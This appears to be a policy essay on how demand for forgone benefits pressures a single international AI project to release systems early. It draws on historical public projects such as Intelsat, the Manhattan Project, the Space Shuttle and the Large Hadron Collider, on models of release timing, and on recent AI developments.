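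In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They assumed that the rice could have been ready in 2002. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in the Philippines, argued that it was not ready even when the estimate appeared, since the breeders' own field trials had shown disappointing yields. The size of the benefit was also uncertain. Alexander Stein and colleagues had calculated in 2006 that Golden Rice could save India between 0.2 million and 1.4 million years of healthy life a year, depending mostly on how many people ate it.

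More than a hundred Nobel laureates demanded in 2016 that Greenpeace end its opposition to Golden Rice. The families who stood to gain made no comparable demand. A mother whose child goes blind from a poor diet has no reason to think of a seed she has never heard of, and vitamin A capsules can prevent the same blindness.

Driverless cars are a harder case to explain, because they work and millions of people have seen them. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated that allowing driverless cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

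Waymo, the largest American operator, published results in 2025 from 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company was evaluating its own cars, and the distance was too short to conclude much about deaths, since human drivers would cause fewer than one in that many miles. Still, the results are far better than the RAND study's argument requires.

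They have not moved politicians much. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the proposal in February because the legislature would not support it. Individual accidents have had more effect. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, partly because officials thought the company had withheld footage. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a Californian school, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation.

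### Four conditions

These cases suggest that forgone benefits become visible under four conditions: a working product exists, people know they personally are waiting for it, some of them are organised, and others elsewhere already have it.

| Case | Working product | People who know they are waiting | Organised supporters | Use elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS drugs, 1986–92 | AZT; others unproven | Yes | Very strong | Mostly patients in trials | New rules and faster reviews |
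| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Nearly everyone | Governments themselves | Britain | Decisions hours or days sooner |
| Golden Rice | Disputed for years | Hardly any | Scientists, not families | None before 2021 | Little movement in two decades |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Few | Companies; drivers oppose | Other cities | Slow, city by city |

Driverless cars clearly meet two of the conditions, a working product and use elsewhere, but progress is still slow. They lack people who know they are waiting. Nobody can identify the pedestrians a safer car would have saved, just as nobody could identify which vaccinated people would otherwise have died. But a woman of 85 knew she was waiting for a dose of the vaccine, whereas pedestrians don't think of themselves as waiting for a better driver.

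There are few cases, and the conditions tend to occur together, because patients who know what they want are easier to organise. The COVID-19 vaccines were also developed during an emergency. Ranking the four conditions would therefore be rash, but a project without rivals should probably expect the most pressure over a medical use and much less over a general gain in safety or growth, even if the general gain is larger.

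### A model that people know by its results

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

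OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. This is enough to show outsiders that the model is very capable without letting them use it.

Mathematicians' response went beyond asking for the model sooner. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's best-known prize, warned in an open letter that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton urged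 companies to publish results promptly, disclose the prompts and computing used, and avoid treating discoveries as marketing.

Three weeks later some of them did ask for speed. On 27 October theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a statement, apparently from the advisory group, about work that OpenAI was still holding back. According to the statement, OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, which was now complete, so there was "no scientific reason for delaying the release any further". The demand was probably for a proof and not the model, because Lean checks proofs. But a single AI project would face the same difficulty, because once it gives a reason for a delay, outsiders can check whether the reason still holds. If it says it is waiting for a particular test, it has in effect made the end of that test its deadline for release.

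The strongest complaint was about unequal access. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London, Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said open models could not compete with the best ones, so two American companies would control one of mathematics' main tools. OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised $5 million to a fund that gives some researchers access. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College pointed out that no institution in Romania, where she was born, could apply. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, contrasted the companies with CERN, where a research board with scientific advisers decides who may use the particle collider. The meeting produced no joint statement, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026).

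Mathematicians meet all four conditions to some degree. The model works, they know what they would do with it, they are well organised for such a small profession, and some of them can already use something similar. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) says Meta had recently reported that its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says Anthropic and Google have also reported advances. Yet by early November the mathematicians still had no release date. There are few of them, lives do not depend on new theorems, and they can read the published proofs without the model. OpenAI had also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best released models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

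Medical results would create more pressure, though perhaps not for a release. Suppose a project published 372 promising drug designs from a system that it kept to itself. Patients whose diseases the drugs might treat would turn to drug companies and the FDA, because the designs would still need trials. Patients with other diseases would ask the project to work on theirs next, which it could do on its own machines. People would press for a release only if they needed to use the system directly, as a doctor might to diagnose patients, or if the project could not keep up with requests.

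### Comparison under a monopoly

A worldwide monopoly would remove the comparison that made the drug lag and the British vaccinations awkward for other governments. No country would get the system first because its regulator decided differently, and no competitor would offer the public a similar one. The public would have less idea of what it was missing, so v would fall.

The same change would lower w. Americans escaped thalidomide largely because Germany and other countries released it first and their doctors noticed the harm. If Kelsey had been the only drug regulator in the world, no foreign doctors could have shown that her caution was right, and the company might eventually have worn her down. A single AI developer that holds back a dangerous system would have no such evidence from elsewhere, and people might come to see its caution as mere obstruction.

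The project's own tests would partly restore the comparison. If it gave restricted access to a hundred hospitals and their patients lived longer, the other hospitals would serve as a control group. The AZT trial provided such a comparison without any foreign example, since the deaths in the placebo group showed what other patients stood to lose. A better test would show more clearly what everyone outside it loses by waiting.

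A hospital trial would reveal the harms much less reliably than the benefits. Doctors could count frequent mistakes such as bad medical advice, but a trial with restricted access is a poor test for a catastrophe that comes only after general release. If a monopolist relies on such trials, people will see most of B and only part of S, and the project will tend to release too early.

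## What happened in public projects without a market rival

Unlike a drug regulator, a single AI project would judge its own work, and its members would have paid for it. A few large public projects have been in a similar position, with no company selling an equivalent. They include Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as his model; the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; NASA's Space Shuttle; and the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

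The same questions apply to each project: which rival was absent, who wanted the result, how that demand reached engineers and managers, and what happened to the schedule and to safety. Every project faced some kind of rivalry, so telling whether demand or competition caused the hurry takes some care.

### Intelsat's mandate

In 1962 nobody was selling telephone calls by satellite, but the U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* required the new services to be available "as promptly as possible" and to cover the whole world "at the earliest practicable date". It also called for attention to poorer countries. In his *Remarks Upon Signing the Communications Satellite Act*, President Kennedy (1962) said the benefits should be possible "within a few years".

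The act provided for Comsat, a private company under government supervision, to build the network with other countries. Comsat offered its shares to the public in June 1964, and on the first day investors asked for more than it had to sell. The company had over 130,000 shareholders after the sale, according to its fifteenth-anniversary chronology (COMSAT, 1978).

Two months later the United States and its allies created Intelsat, which would own the satellites while Comsat managed them. The treaty text, in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), called for a first satellite in synchronous orbit, where it would stay above one point on the equator, in 1965 and basic global coverage in the latter part of 1967. Speed was therefore both a legal duty and a treaty objective before Intelsat had launched anything.

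### Sixty days of deadlock

The treaty also made it hard for members to delay the timetable, because each member's votes were proportional to its investment. The United States had 61% of the votes, the European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%.

Ordinary decisions needed only a majority, so the United States could make them alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with at least 12.5 votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had fewer than that, so the European members could block such a decision if they stayed united.

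But if sixty days passed without a decision, the number of extra votes could drop from 12.5 to 8.5. Washington could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan, even if every European member objected. (Britain, the second-largest investor, had 8.4 votes, just too few to be enough on its own.)

The lower number applied only to decisions that the timetable depended on: the type of satellite for global coverage, and the budgets, contracts and launches needed to meet the 1965 and 1967 targets. For decisions on the price of a satellite circuit or the standards for ground stations, the number stayed at 12.5 however long the argument lasted. A united Europe could therefore block decisions on price indefinitely, but could block decisions on the start date for only two months.

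MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) report in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that members made most decisions unanimously in practice. Members may have rarely disagreed, or those who knew they would lose after sixty days may have settled early. In the second case, the rule had an effect without anyone using it.

As Intelsat grew, newcomers' shares reduced everyone else's. If newcomers had taken all of the 17% that the treaty allowed them, Canada, Australia and Japan together would have had only about seven votes, and the United States would have needed at least one more supporter. It probably could have found one easily among the newcomers, since many of them had no satellite link yet.

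A similar clause in an AI treaty would let cautious members delay a release for two months while they asked for more tests. If the tests took a year, the release would go ahead before they were finished. The clause suited Intelsat because a bad decision about satellites would mostly have wasted money. For the same reason, its success there is weak evidence that such a clause would be safe elsewhere.

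### A year and a half late

Intelsat met its first target. Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite, went up in April 1965. It could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel, and five countries had access to it.

The second target slipped for technical reasons. Comsat did not order the satellites for the global network until June 1966, and it planned the first launch for 1968, already too late for the 1967 target. In September 1968 the first rocket veered off course and a safety officer destroyed it. Comsat tried again three months later and succeeded.

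Global coverage began on 1 July 1969, about a year and a half late. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Intelsat then had three satellites over the Atlantic, three over the Pacific and a seventh over the Indian Ocean that linked London and Tokyo. The treaty let members overrule a reluctant government, but this power could not prevent rocket failures.

The hurry did little damage. Three of the eight satellites that Comsat launched in that series never reached their proper orbit. Intelsat lost money and capacity, but the satellites carried no crew.

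Nineteen days after coverage became global, Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, and hundreds of millions of people watched by satellite. NASA had also been the customer most eager for early service, and in November 1965 Comsat ordered a series of satellites to give it early support for the Apollo missions. Whalen writes in *Communications Satellites*, a history published by NASA, that NASA's circuits accounted for much of the system's early use.

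A White House file that opens with a memo from Clark (1969) shows how this demand reached the managers. It includes a letter from Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, written two days before the landing. He said Intelsat had set up the NASA circuits because of an "urgent requirement of the U.S. Government", under a special arrangement that the other members did not want to become a precedent. Some circuits fell below the normal international standard, but NASA accepted them because it needed the links by a certain date. McCormack argued that they helped protect the astronauts' lives.

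So one powerful user with a deadline got its service early, at lower quality and on terms no ordinary telephone company could have got. A single AI project might make similar exceptions for a member's army or health service long before it agreed to a general release.

### Prestige, AT&T and cables

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, but the Americans who founded it were thinking about rivals. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a Moon landing and a global satellite system. MacAskill and Hadshar think that the government wanted a quick victory in a field where it was ahead, and that it hoped to win over developing countries before they turned to communism.

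It also wanted to forestall AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States. In 1960 AT&T had told American regulators that it planned its own satellite network. Officials expected this network to serve mainly rich countries, where most of the traffic was, and they didn't want a private monopoly negotiating with foreign governments. They also worried that new Atlantic cables, planned for 1966, would take the customers before the satellites were ready.

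These motives explain much of the hurry up to 1964, but less of it afterwards. AT&T became a large shareholder in Comsat instead of a competitor, and the Soviet Union's own network did not launch until 1971 and stayed small. The remaining pressure came from the treaty's targets, the shareholders and NASA. But NASA, Intelsat's biggest customer, was in a hurry largely because of the Soviet Union, so the race still put pressure on Intelsat indirectly.

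The US government also gave up some speed to get wider coverage when demands for the two conflicted. MacAskill and Hadshar judge that letting AT&T build its network would probably have been the fastest way to an international service, though not a global one. The government preferred a system that would reach poor countries too.

### Domestic satellites had to wait

Demand for satellites did not always bring a quick decision. In 1965, the American television network ABC proposed satellites for use within the United States. Intelsat was already using the technology, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had to give permission, spent years considering who should own such satellites and on what terms.

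By October 1971 the White House had lost patience with the delay. Clay Whitehead, its director of telecommunications policy, wrote to the FCC's chairman that suppliers had waited more than six years while the government kept re-examining the question. He said customers were waiting too, and companies had the money to serve them and wanted to. He added that a prompt decision could bring as much as $450 million of investment to the aerospace and electronics industries, which had been losing government work.

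The FCC approved Comsat's domestic plans in December 1972. Canada had already launched a domestic satellite that year, and the American company RCA rented circuits on it until RCA could launch its own. The first American domestic satellite was launched in April 1974, nearly nine years after ABC's proposal.

Two of the conditions that made delay visible in drug approval, a working product and organised supporters, were present from the start. A third, use in another country, came later. Together they were not enough to hurry the FCC, which had promised no date and whose budget did not depend on satellite revenue. Intelsat's managers had both a date and investors, which may matter more to an organisation than the number of people who want its product.

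Intelsat's monopoly ended gradually. Other countries built domestic and regional systems, and deregulation in the 1980s opened the market to new companies, as Pelton (2025), a former Intelsat official, describes.

### The atomic bomb after Germany

The scientists who first urged the American government to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one. That fear lost most of its basis in late November 1944, when Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Its scientific director, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

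Work in the United States didn't slow down. On 30 December 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the army's chief of staff that the first bomb should be ready by about 1 August 1945. It was ready on time, and an American crew dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August, when the weather cleared. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the work than in the months after Germany surrendered.

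Secrecy is part of the explanation. Few people at Los Alamos knew what Goudsmit had found, and some officials suspected that the Germans had planted the papers. Alsos did not capture the main German physicists until the spring. But by May 1945 nobody could still fear a German bomb, and the project continued at full speed.

The war with Japan gave the American government a new reason to want the bomb, which officials expected to end the war. They did not think Japan was close to having one, so they were no longer racing a rival to build it. More than 12,000 Americans died in the battle for Okinawa between April and June, and the army planned to invade Japan's home islands in November. The people making the decision could see that each month of delay would mean more American deaths.

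In the Manhattan Project, the demand pressure came from the government itself. It paid for the project, managed it and was its only user, so nobody had to lobby for the bomb. The public couldn't have asked for it, because hardly anyone knew it existed. The people the two bombs killed, between 110,000 and 210,000 by most estimates, had no say. When a project answers only to its members, they may give full weight to their own benefits and almost ignore the harm to outsiders.

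The money already spent was another reason to continue. The project cost about $2 billion, most of which the government had spent or committed by the end of 1944. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned President Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face relentless investigation and criticism. A finished bomb was officials' best defence against the charge that they had wasted the money.

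Past spending is usually a bad reason to finish something, but here it had also lowered the cost of finishing. The huge factories for uranium and plutonium were already running, so a little more time and money would produce a weapon. An AI project that has just completed a training run would be in much the same position.

There was also still some rivalry. Some American leaders hoped that the bomb would end the war before the Soviet Union could gain much from joining it, and would make the Soviets easier to deal with afterwards. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, but the remaining rivalry makes the months after Germany's defeat a poor test of what a project does when it has no rivals at all.

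### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined only because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave. He is the only scientist known to have quit the laboratory for that reason.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. A few agreed with him but were afraid of harming their careers. He thought most were content to leave the moral question to somebody else.

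His departure had no effect on the work. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they heard that he was worried about his family in Poland. Even if he had been free to speak, the project could easily have replaced one physicist among thousands of staff. Resigning in protest works as a safeguard only if many staff leave at once and say why.

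Other scientists objected later to how the bomb might be used. In July 1945 about seventy people at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. By then the bomb was nearly finished, and they had no influence over the people who would decide whether to use it.

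The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July, the day before Truman met Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam. Truman wanted the result before the talks, and Groves was determined to provide it. When a thunderstorm arrived that night, he and Oppenheimer delayed the test by only an hour and a half. Fallout drifted over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning, and the army evacuated none of them. The scientists had worked out beforehand that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, but they took much less care over fallout, a smaller danger that was far more likely.

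### The Shuttle's promised flights

NASA won approval for the Space Shuttle in 1972 by promising frequent, cheap flights. The government planned to launch nearly all American satellites on the Shuttle and to let the older rockets go out of production, which would have left NASA with almost no competition at home.

Europe developed the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, partly because the United States controlled launches. When France and Germany needed a launch for their Symphonie communications satellites in the early 1970s, the United States agreed only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments decided in 1973 to pay for a rocket of their own, so a restriction that protected Intelsat's American-led monopoly helped create a competitor to the American monopoly on launches. Whalen notes that even Intelsat used Ariane for some of its fifth generation of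 satellites.

The Shuttle never came close to its promised schedule. One early plan had a flight every week. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. On 28 January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The presidential commission under William Rogers found that the flight rate had strained the whole organisation. Technicians were taking parts from one Shuttle to get another ready, and astronauts' training was falling behind. The commission also thought NASA's commitments to its customers might sometimes have obscured engineers' concerns.

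The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), because cold stiffened the rubber seals between the boosters' sections. NASA managers challenged them, and one asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The commission concluded that they had done so to accommodate a major customer. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), and a seal failed.

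The commission investigated rumours that the White House had wanted Challenger in space before the president's annual address to Congress that evening, and found no outside interference. Political demand had reached managers years earlier, through the schedule of flights they were expected to complete. A House of Representatives committee found that the push for 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe operations, and admitted that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure.

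Competition from Europe's Ariane rocket was partly to blame for the pressure on NASA to launch, since NASA was cutting its prices to keep commercial customers. But Challenger was carrying a NASA satellite and a schoolteacher, and NASA was not going to lose either of them to Europe. The two launches with the least room for delay, a mission to Jupiter and a mission around the Sun, had no competitor either. They had to leave in May or wait about thirteen months for the planets to line up again.

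### A deadline for the space station

After the accident, NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months, and President Reagan stopped it from launching commercial satellites. This ended most of its competition with Ariane in 1986. If that competition had been the main cause of the schedule pressure, the pressure should have eased permanently.

The pressure to launch came back in another form. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The board that investigated the accident gave much of its attention to 19 February 2004, the date NASA was due to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station.

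The International Space Station was billions of dollars over budget, and the White House had in effect put NASA on probation. Launching Node 2 on time would show that the agency could keep a promise, and would let Europe and Japan attach the laboratories they had built. Meeting the date required about ten Shuttle flights in sixteen months, and managers received a screensaver that counted down the days to the launch.

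In October 2002, foam had come off the same part of the tank and hit one of the boosters, and managers let the next Shuttle fly anyway. When foam hit Columbia in January, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras, but managers did not pursue the requests. Managers worried, among other things, that treating the foam as a serious problem would delay the following flight. The board concluded that the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions in the months before the launch and might well have subtly affected how managers dealt with the foam.

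Columbia is better evidence than Challenger of what can happen without a rival, because Russia, the old competitor, was a partner in the station and no company was offering to build another. The pressure came from a promise to the people who controlled the budget rather than from public demand for Node 2, and it was strong even though very few people would have suffered from a year's delay. NASA had put off Columbia's last mission, a research flight, by two years while it gave priority to other work, but it was much less willing to miss a date it had given the White House.

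Node 2 launched in October 2007, more than three and a half years later than NASA had promised the space station's partners, but the project survived the delay.

### The collider's lost year

CERN sent the first beam of protons around the Large Hadron Collider on 10 September 2008, with television crews watching. Nine days later, during a test without beam, an electrical connection between two magnets failed. The resulting arc punctured a container of liquid helium, and about six tonnes of helium escaped. The pressure pushed magnets weighing many tonnes off their supports. The tunnel was empty, and nobody was hurt.

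Engineers had tested seven of the machine's eight sectors at high current before the first beam. They had tested the eighth, where the accident happened, only at lower current. CERN had announced in August the date of the first beam, which may have given it a reason not to wait for the eighth sector's high-current test. The accident would probably have happened during that test whether it came before or after the ceremony.

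CERN brought 53 magnets to the surface for repair or replacement and added a system to detect faulty connections earlier. Beams circulated again in November 2009, fourteen months after the accident. But measurements had shown that other connections, among about ten thousand in total, were also suspect. CERN therefore ran the machine at half its planned energy from 2010 and put off the full repair until 2013.

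Few people outside physics had any reason to object. No patient or company was waiting for collisions, and most taxpayers in the member states would not have noticed whether the collider was on. The most vocal outsiders had wanted it to stay off. In 2008, small groups went to court in the United States and Europe because they feared it would create a black hole.

Physicists wanted the collider running again quickly. Thousands of them had spent years on its detectors, and doctoral students needed data to finish their degrees. CERN also had a scientific rival, the Tevatron near Chicago, whose researchers hoped to find signs of the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, before CERN could. Early in 2009 CERN decided to run the collider through the following winter, even though electricity cost more then, to make up some of the lost time.

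This pressure affected how CERN repaired the collider more than how carefully it worked. CERN ran the machine at half energy instead of keeping it off for another year to fix every connection. This gave the physicists most of what they wanted with a much smaller risk of another accident, and they announced the Higgs boson in July 2012, before the full repair had begun. CERN could reduce the risk this way because it knew that the danger came from high currents. Restricted access to an AI system might offer a similar compromise, provided that the project knows what makes the system dangerous.

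### Near, promised and usable benefits

| | Intelsat | Manhattan Project | Space Shuttle | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent rival | Another global satellite network | A German bomb, from late 1944 | Most other American launchers | Any commercial competitor |
| Remaining rivalry | Soviet prestige, cables, at first AT&T | Japan as an enemy, the Soviet Union | Ariane, mostly before 1986 | The Tevatron |
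| Who wanted the result | US government, NASA, member states | US government | Satellite owners, later the White House and station partners | Physicists |
| How demand reached managers | Law, treaty targets, a NASA contract | Direct orders | Flight lists, then a budget deadline | The physicists who used it |
| Schedule | About 18 months late | On the forecast date | Far fewer flights than promised | 14 months of repairs, then half energy |
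| Safety | Satellites lost, nobody hurt | No evacuation from test fallout | Two crews lost | No injuries, cautious restart |

A government can hurry a project without any public demand if it expects a large benefit soon, as with the bomb. Managers can hurry one even when the benefit isn't large if they have promised their funders a date, as with the space station. The collider's discoveries were years away and only physicists could use them directly, and CERN found it comparatively easy to wait. Intelsat had promised benefits that people could soon use, and its founders wrote a voting rule to stop members from delaying them.

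A frontier AI system would probably be more like Intelsat's network than the collider, because member governments and their citizens could use it immediately. But the project could avoid some of the pressure NASA faced by promising its funders less.

These four cases can't establish a rule. People remember them because they were important or went badly wrong, and a public project that waited for more tests would be less likely to come to mind. Treating near, promised and usable as yes-or-no questions gives eight possible combinations of answers, and four projects can cover at most half of them. The projects also differ in other ways that could explain the results. One took place in wartime secrecy, another risked astronauts' lives on every flight, and the collider could run safely at reduced power.

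The Shuttle inquiries can show how schedule pressure contributed to two bad decisions, but they also can't establish how often it leads to one. Investigators looked closely for pressure after the two disasters. Of the Shuttle's 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last, the other 111 brought their crews home, and managers had been under pressure before many of those too.

A more informative study would list all public projects above a certain size, pick out those that faced a choice between more testing and an early start, and record the pressure on them before looking at what happened. The American domestic satellites would belong on that list. Their benefits were near-term and usable, companies had offered to pay for them, and the White House wanted a quick decision, yet they took nearly nine years.

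## Rules that could let a project hold back

Even if a single AI project promised its funders less than NASA did, people would still want what its systems could do. The project could supply some of the benefits without a general release, agree on release criteria in advance, leave the decision to an independent body, or give public reasons for each delay.

### Benefits without a general release

A project could keep its most capable system in the laboratory and still build narrow tools for outside use, such as one that only designs drugs. It could run the system itself and publish the results, as OpenAI did with its mathematical manuscripts. It could also give hospitals restricted access, or share its revenue with countries that have no access. These options all reduce B, the benefit people miss while they wait.

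Sharing revenue would probably satisfy the fewest people. MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If the project made $100 billion a year in profit and every country outside the nine founders qualified, India would get about $1 billion, or 70 cents a person. Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, would get more than $2,000 a person. Shares also give their owners a reason to want an early release, whereas a fixed yearly payment from older systems' revenue would not.

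Cures would matter more, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom works out how they would change the best launch date. He assumes that safety improves quickly for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and slowly after that, as in the schedule described earlier. He also supposes that everyone's death rate falls, on the day AGI arrives, to the very low level that a successful launch would otherwise bring. People would still gain from a launch, because he assumes it would also make life twice as good.

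| Starting risk | Best pause at ordinary death rates | If death rates are already very low | Very low death rates and half the discount rate | If death rates double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

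If the risk starts at 50%, early cures lengthen the best pause by five years, and the extra safety work lowers the risk at launch from about 26% to about 20%. If the risk starts at 20%, early cures don't lengthen the pause. The risk falls to about 10% after 1.3 years, and another year of work would remove only half a percentage point. The planner also discounts the future at 3% a year, so delaying a better life is a loss even if hardly anyone dies in the meantime. At 1.5%, the pauses are much longer, but cures are only part of the reason.

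Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years if people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90% within five years, since most of them could expect to be alive at the launch. But he doubts that medicine would move so fast, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall around the time AGI arrives, partly because specialised systems could help people make new bioweapons. A project that released narrow tools to justify a longer delay could therefore end up with a shorter one if those tools raised death rates.

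### Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI began a broad release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Customers of Daybreak, its cyber-defence programme, were to get access next. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

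Ordinary users appear to get the same underlying model, so the restriction depends on safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests written to get round its rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other filters look for misuse that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also get in the way of honest users by stopping tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and acknowledged that limiting the model would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

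People can benefit from a restricted tool without using it. Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, and the manufacturer fixed them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Anyone who installed the update was safer, even without access to the models.

The group with access tends to grow, though. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's full cyber functions at first, but also that OpenAI saw cyber-defence sales as a critical source of revenue. Two days later the company committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Later that month it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government. By November thousands of security professionals were taking part, although the programme has several levels and many participants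 may not have the strongest functions.

Adding users raises the risk that someone will leak or misuse the system. If each user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 1% with ten users and 95% with 3,000. A project could lower these odds by vetting users carefully, but it would have to keep doing so while governments and sales staff asked it to admit more.

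Partial release can also draw attention to what the project is withholding. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber, another restricted model, had found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Some security researchers complained that limited access put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who could use freely available models with the safeguards removed. That complaint would be weaker if the developer had no rivals, though older models would still be available.

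Suppose people are missing 6 units of benefit and notice 20% of that, so the pressure to release is 1.2. Restricted access then delivers half the benefit, leaving 3 units missing, but the publicity makes people notice 60% of what remains. The pressure rises to 1.8 even though people are missing less. In this example, restricted access reduces the pressure only if people notice less than 40% of what remains, which is double the original share.

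Giving hospitals, banks and defence ministries access first would also change who was asking for a general release. These institutions are well organised, and once they had access they would have less reason to campaign for one. Some might prefer to keep the advantage to themselves. The people left waiting would mostly be individuals and small firms, who find it much harder to put pressure on a government. This could make delay politically easier, but it would do so by serving the most powerful groups first.

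### Criteria agreed in advance

Before a system exists, member governments could agree on the tests it must pass to leave the laboratory. They would then be choosing the tests before anyone had seen what they stood to gain from releasing it.

The earlier example of a project whose S starts at 12 and falls by one each month shows when this would help. Without rivals, the project releases in month 10 if B is 3, and in month 6 if an exciting result makes members value B at 7. Suppose the excitement is misplaced and the true benefit is still 3. Releasing four months early then gains 12 and loses 18, so keeping to the original rule avoids a net loss of 6. If the benefit has risen to 7, releasing early gains 28 and loses 18, so keeping to the rule gives up a net gain of 10. The rule is worth having only if the chance that the excitement is misplaced is more than five in eight.

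Governments have little experience with criteria of this kind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that listed the conditions for ending the treaty entirely. They mostly deal with how a dissatisfied state can withdraw. Finke discusses limiting the computing power used for training, not release, but members of a single project would face similar choices. He judges possible conditions partly by their accuracy (whether they reflect the real danger) and their verifiability (whether everyone can tell that they have been met).

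| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | How interested parties could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to expand as soon as the limit ends, and lobbyists concentrate on the renewal vote |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants the limit to stay could cause an incident |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | A state whose membership is required could refuse to join |
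| Progress in making AI safe and preparing society for it | High | Medium | Developers could work towards the test instead of the underlying aim |

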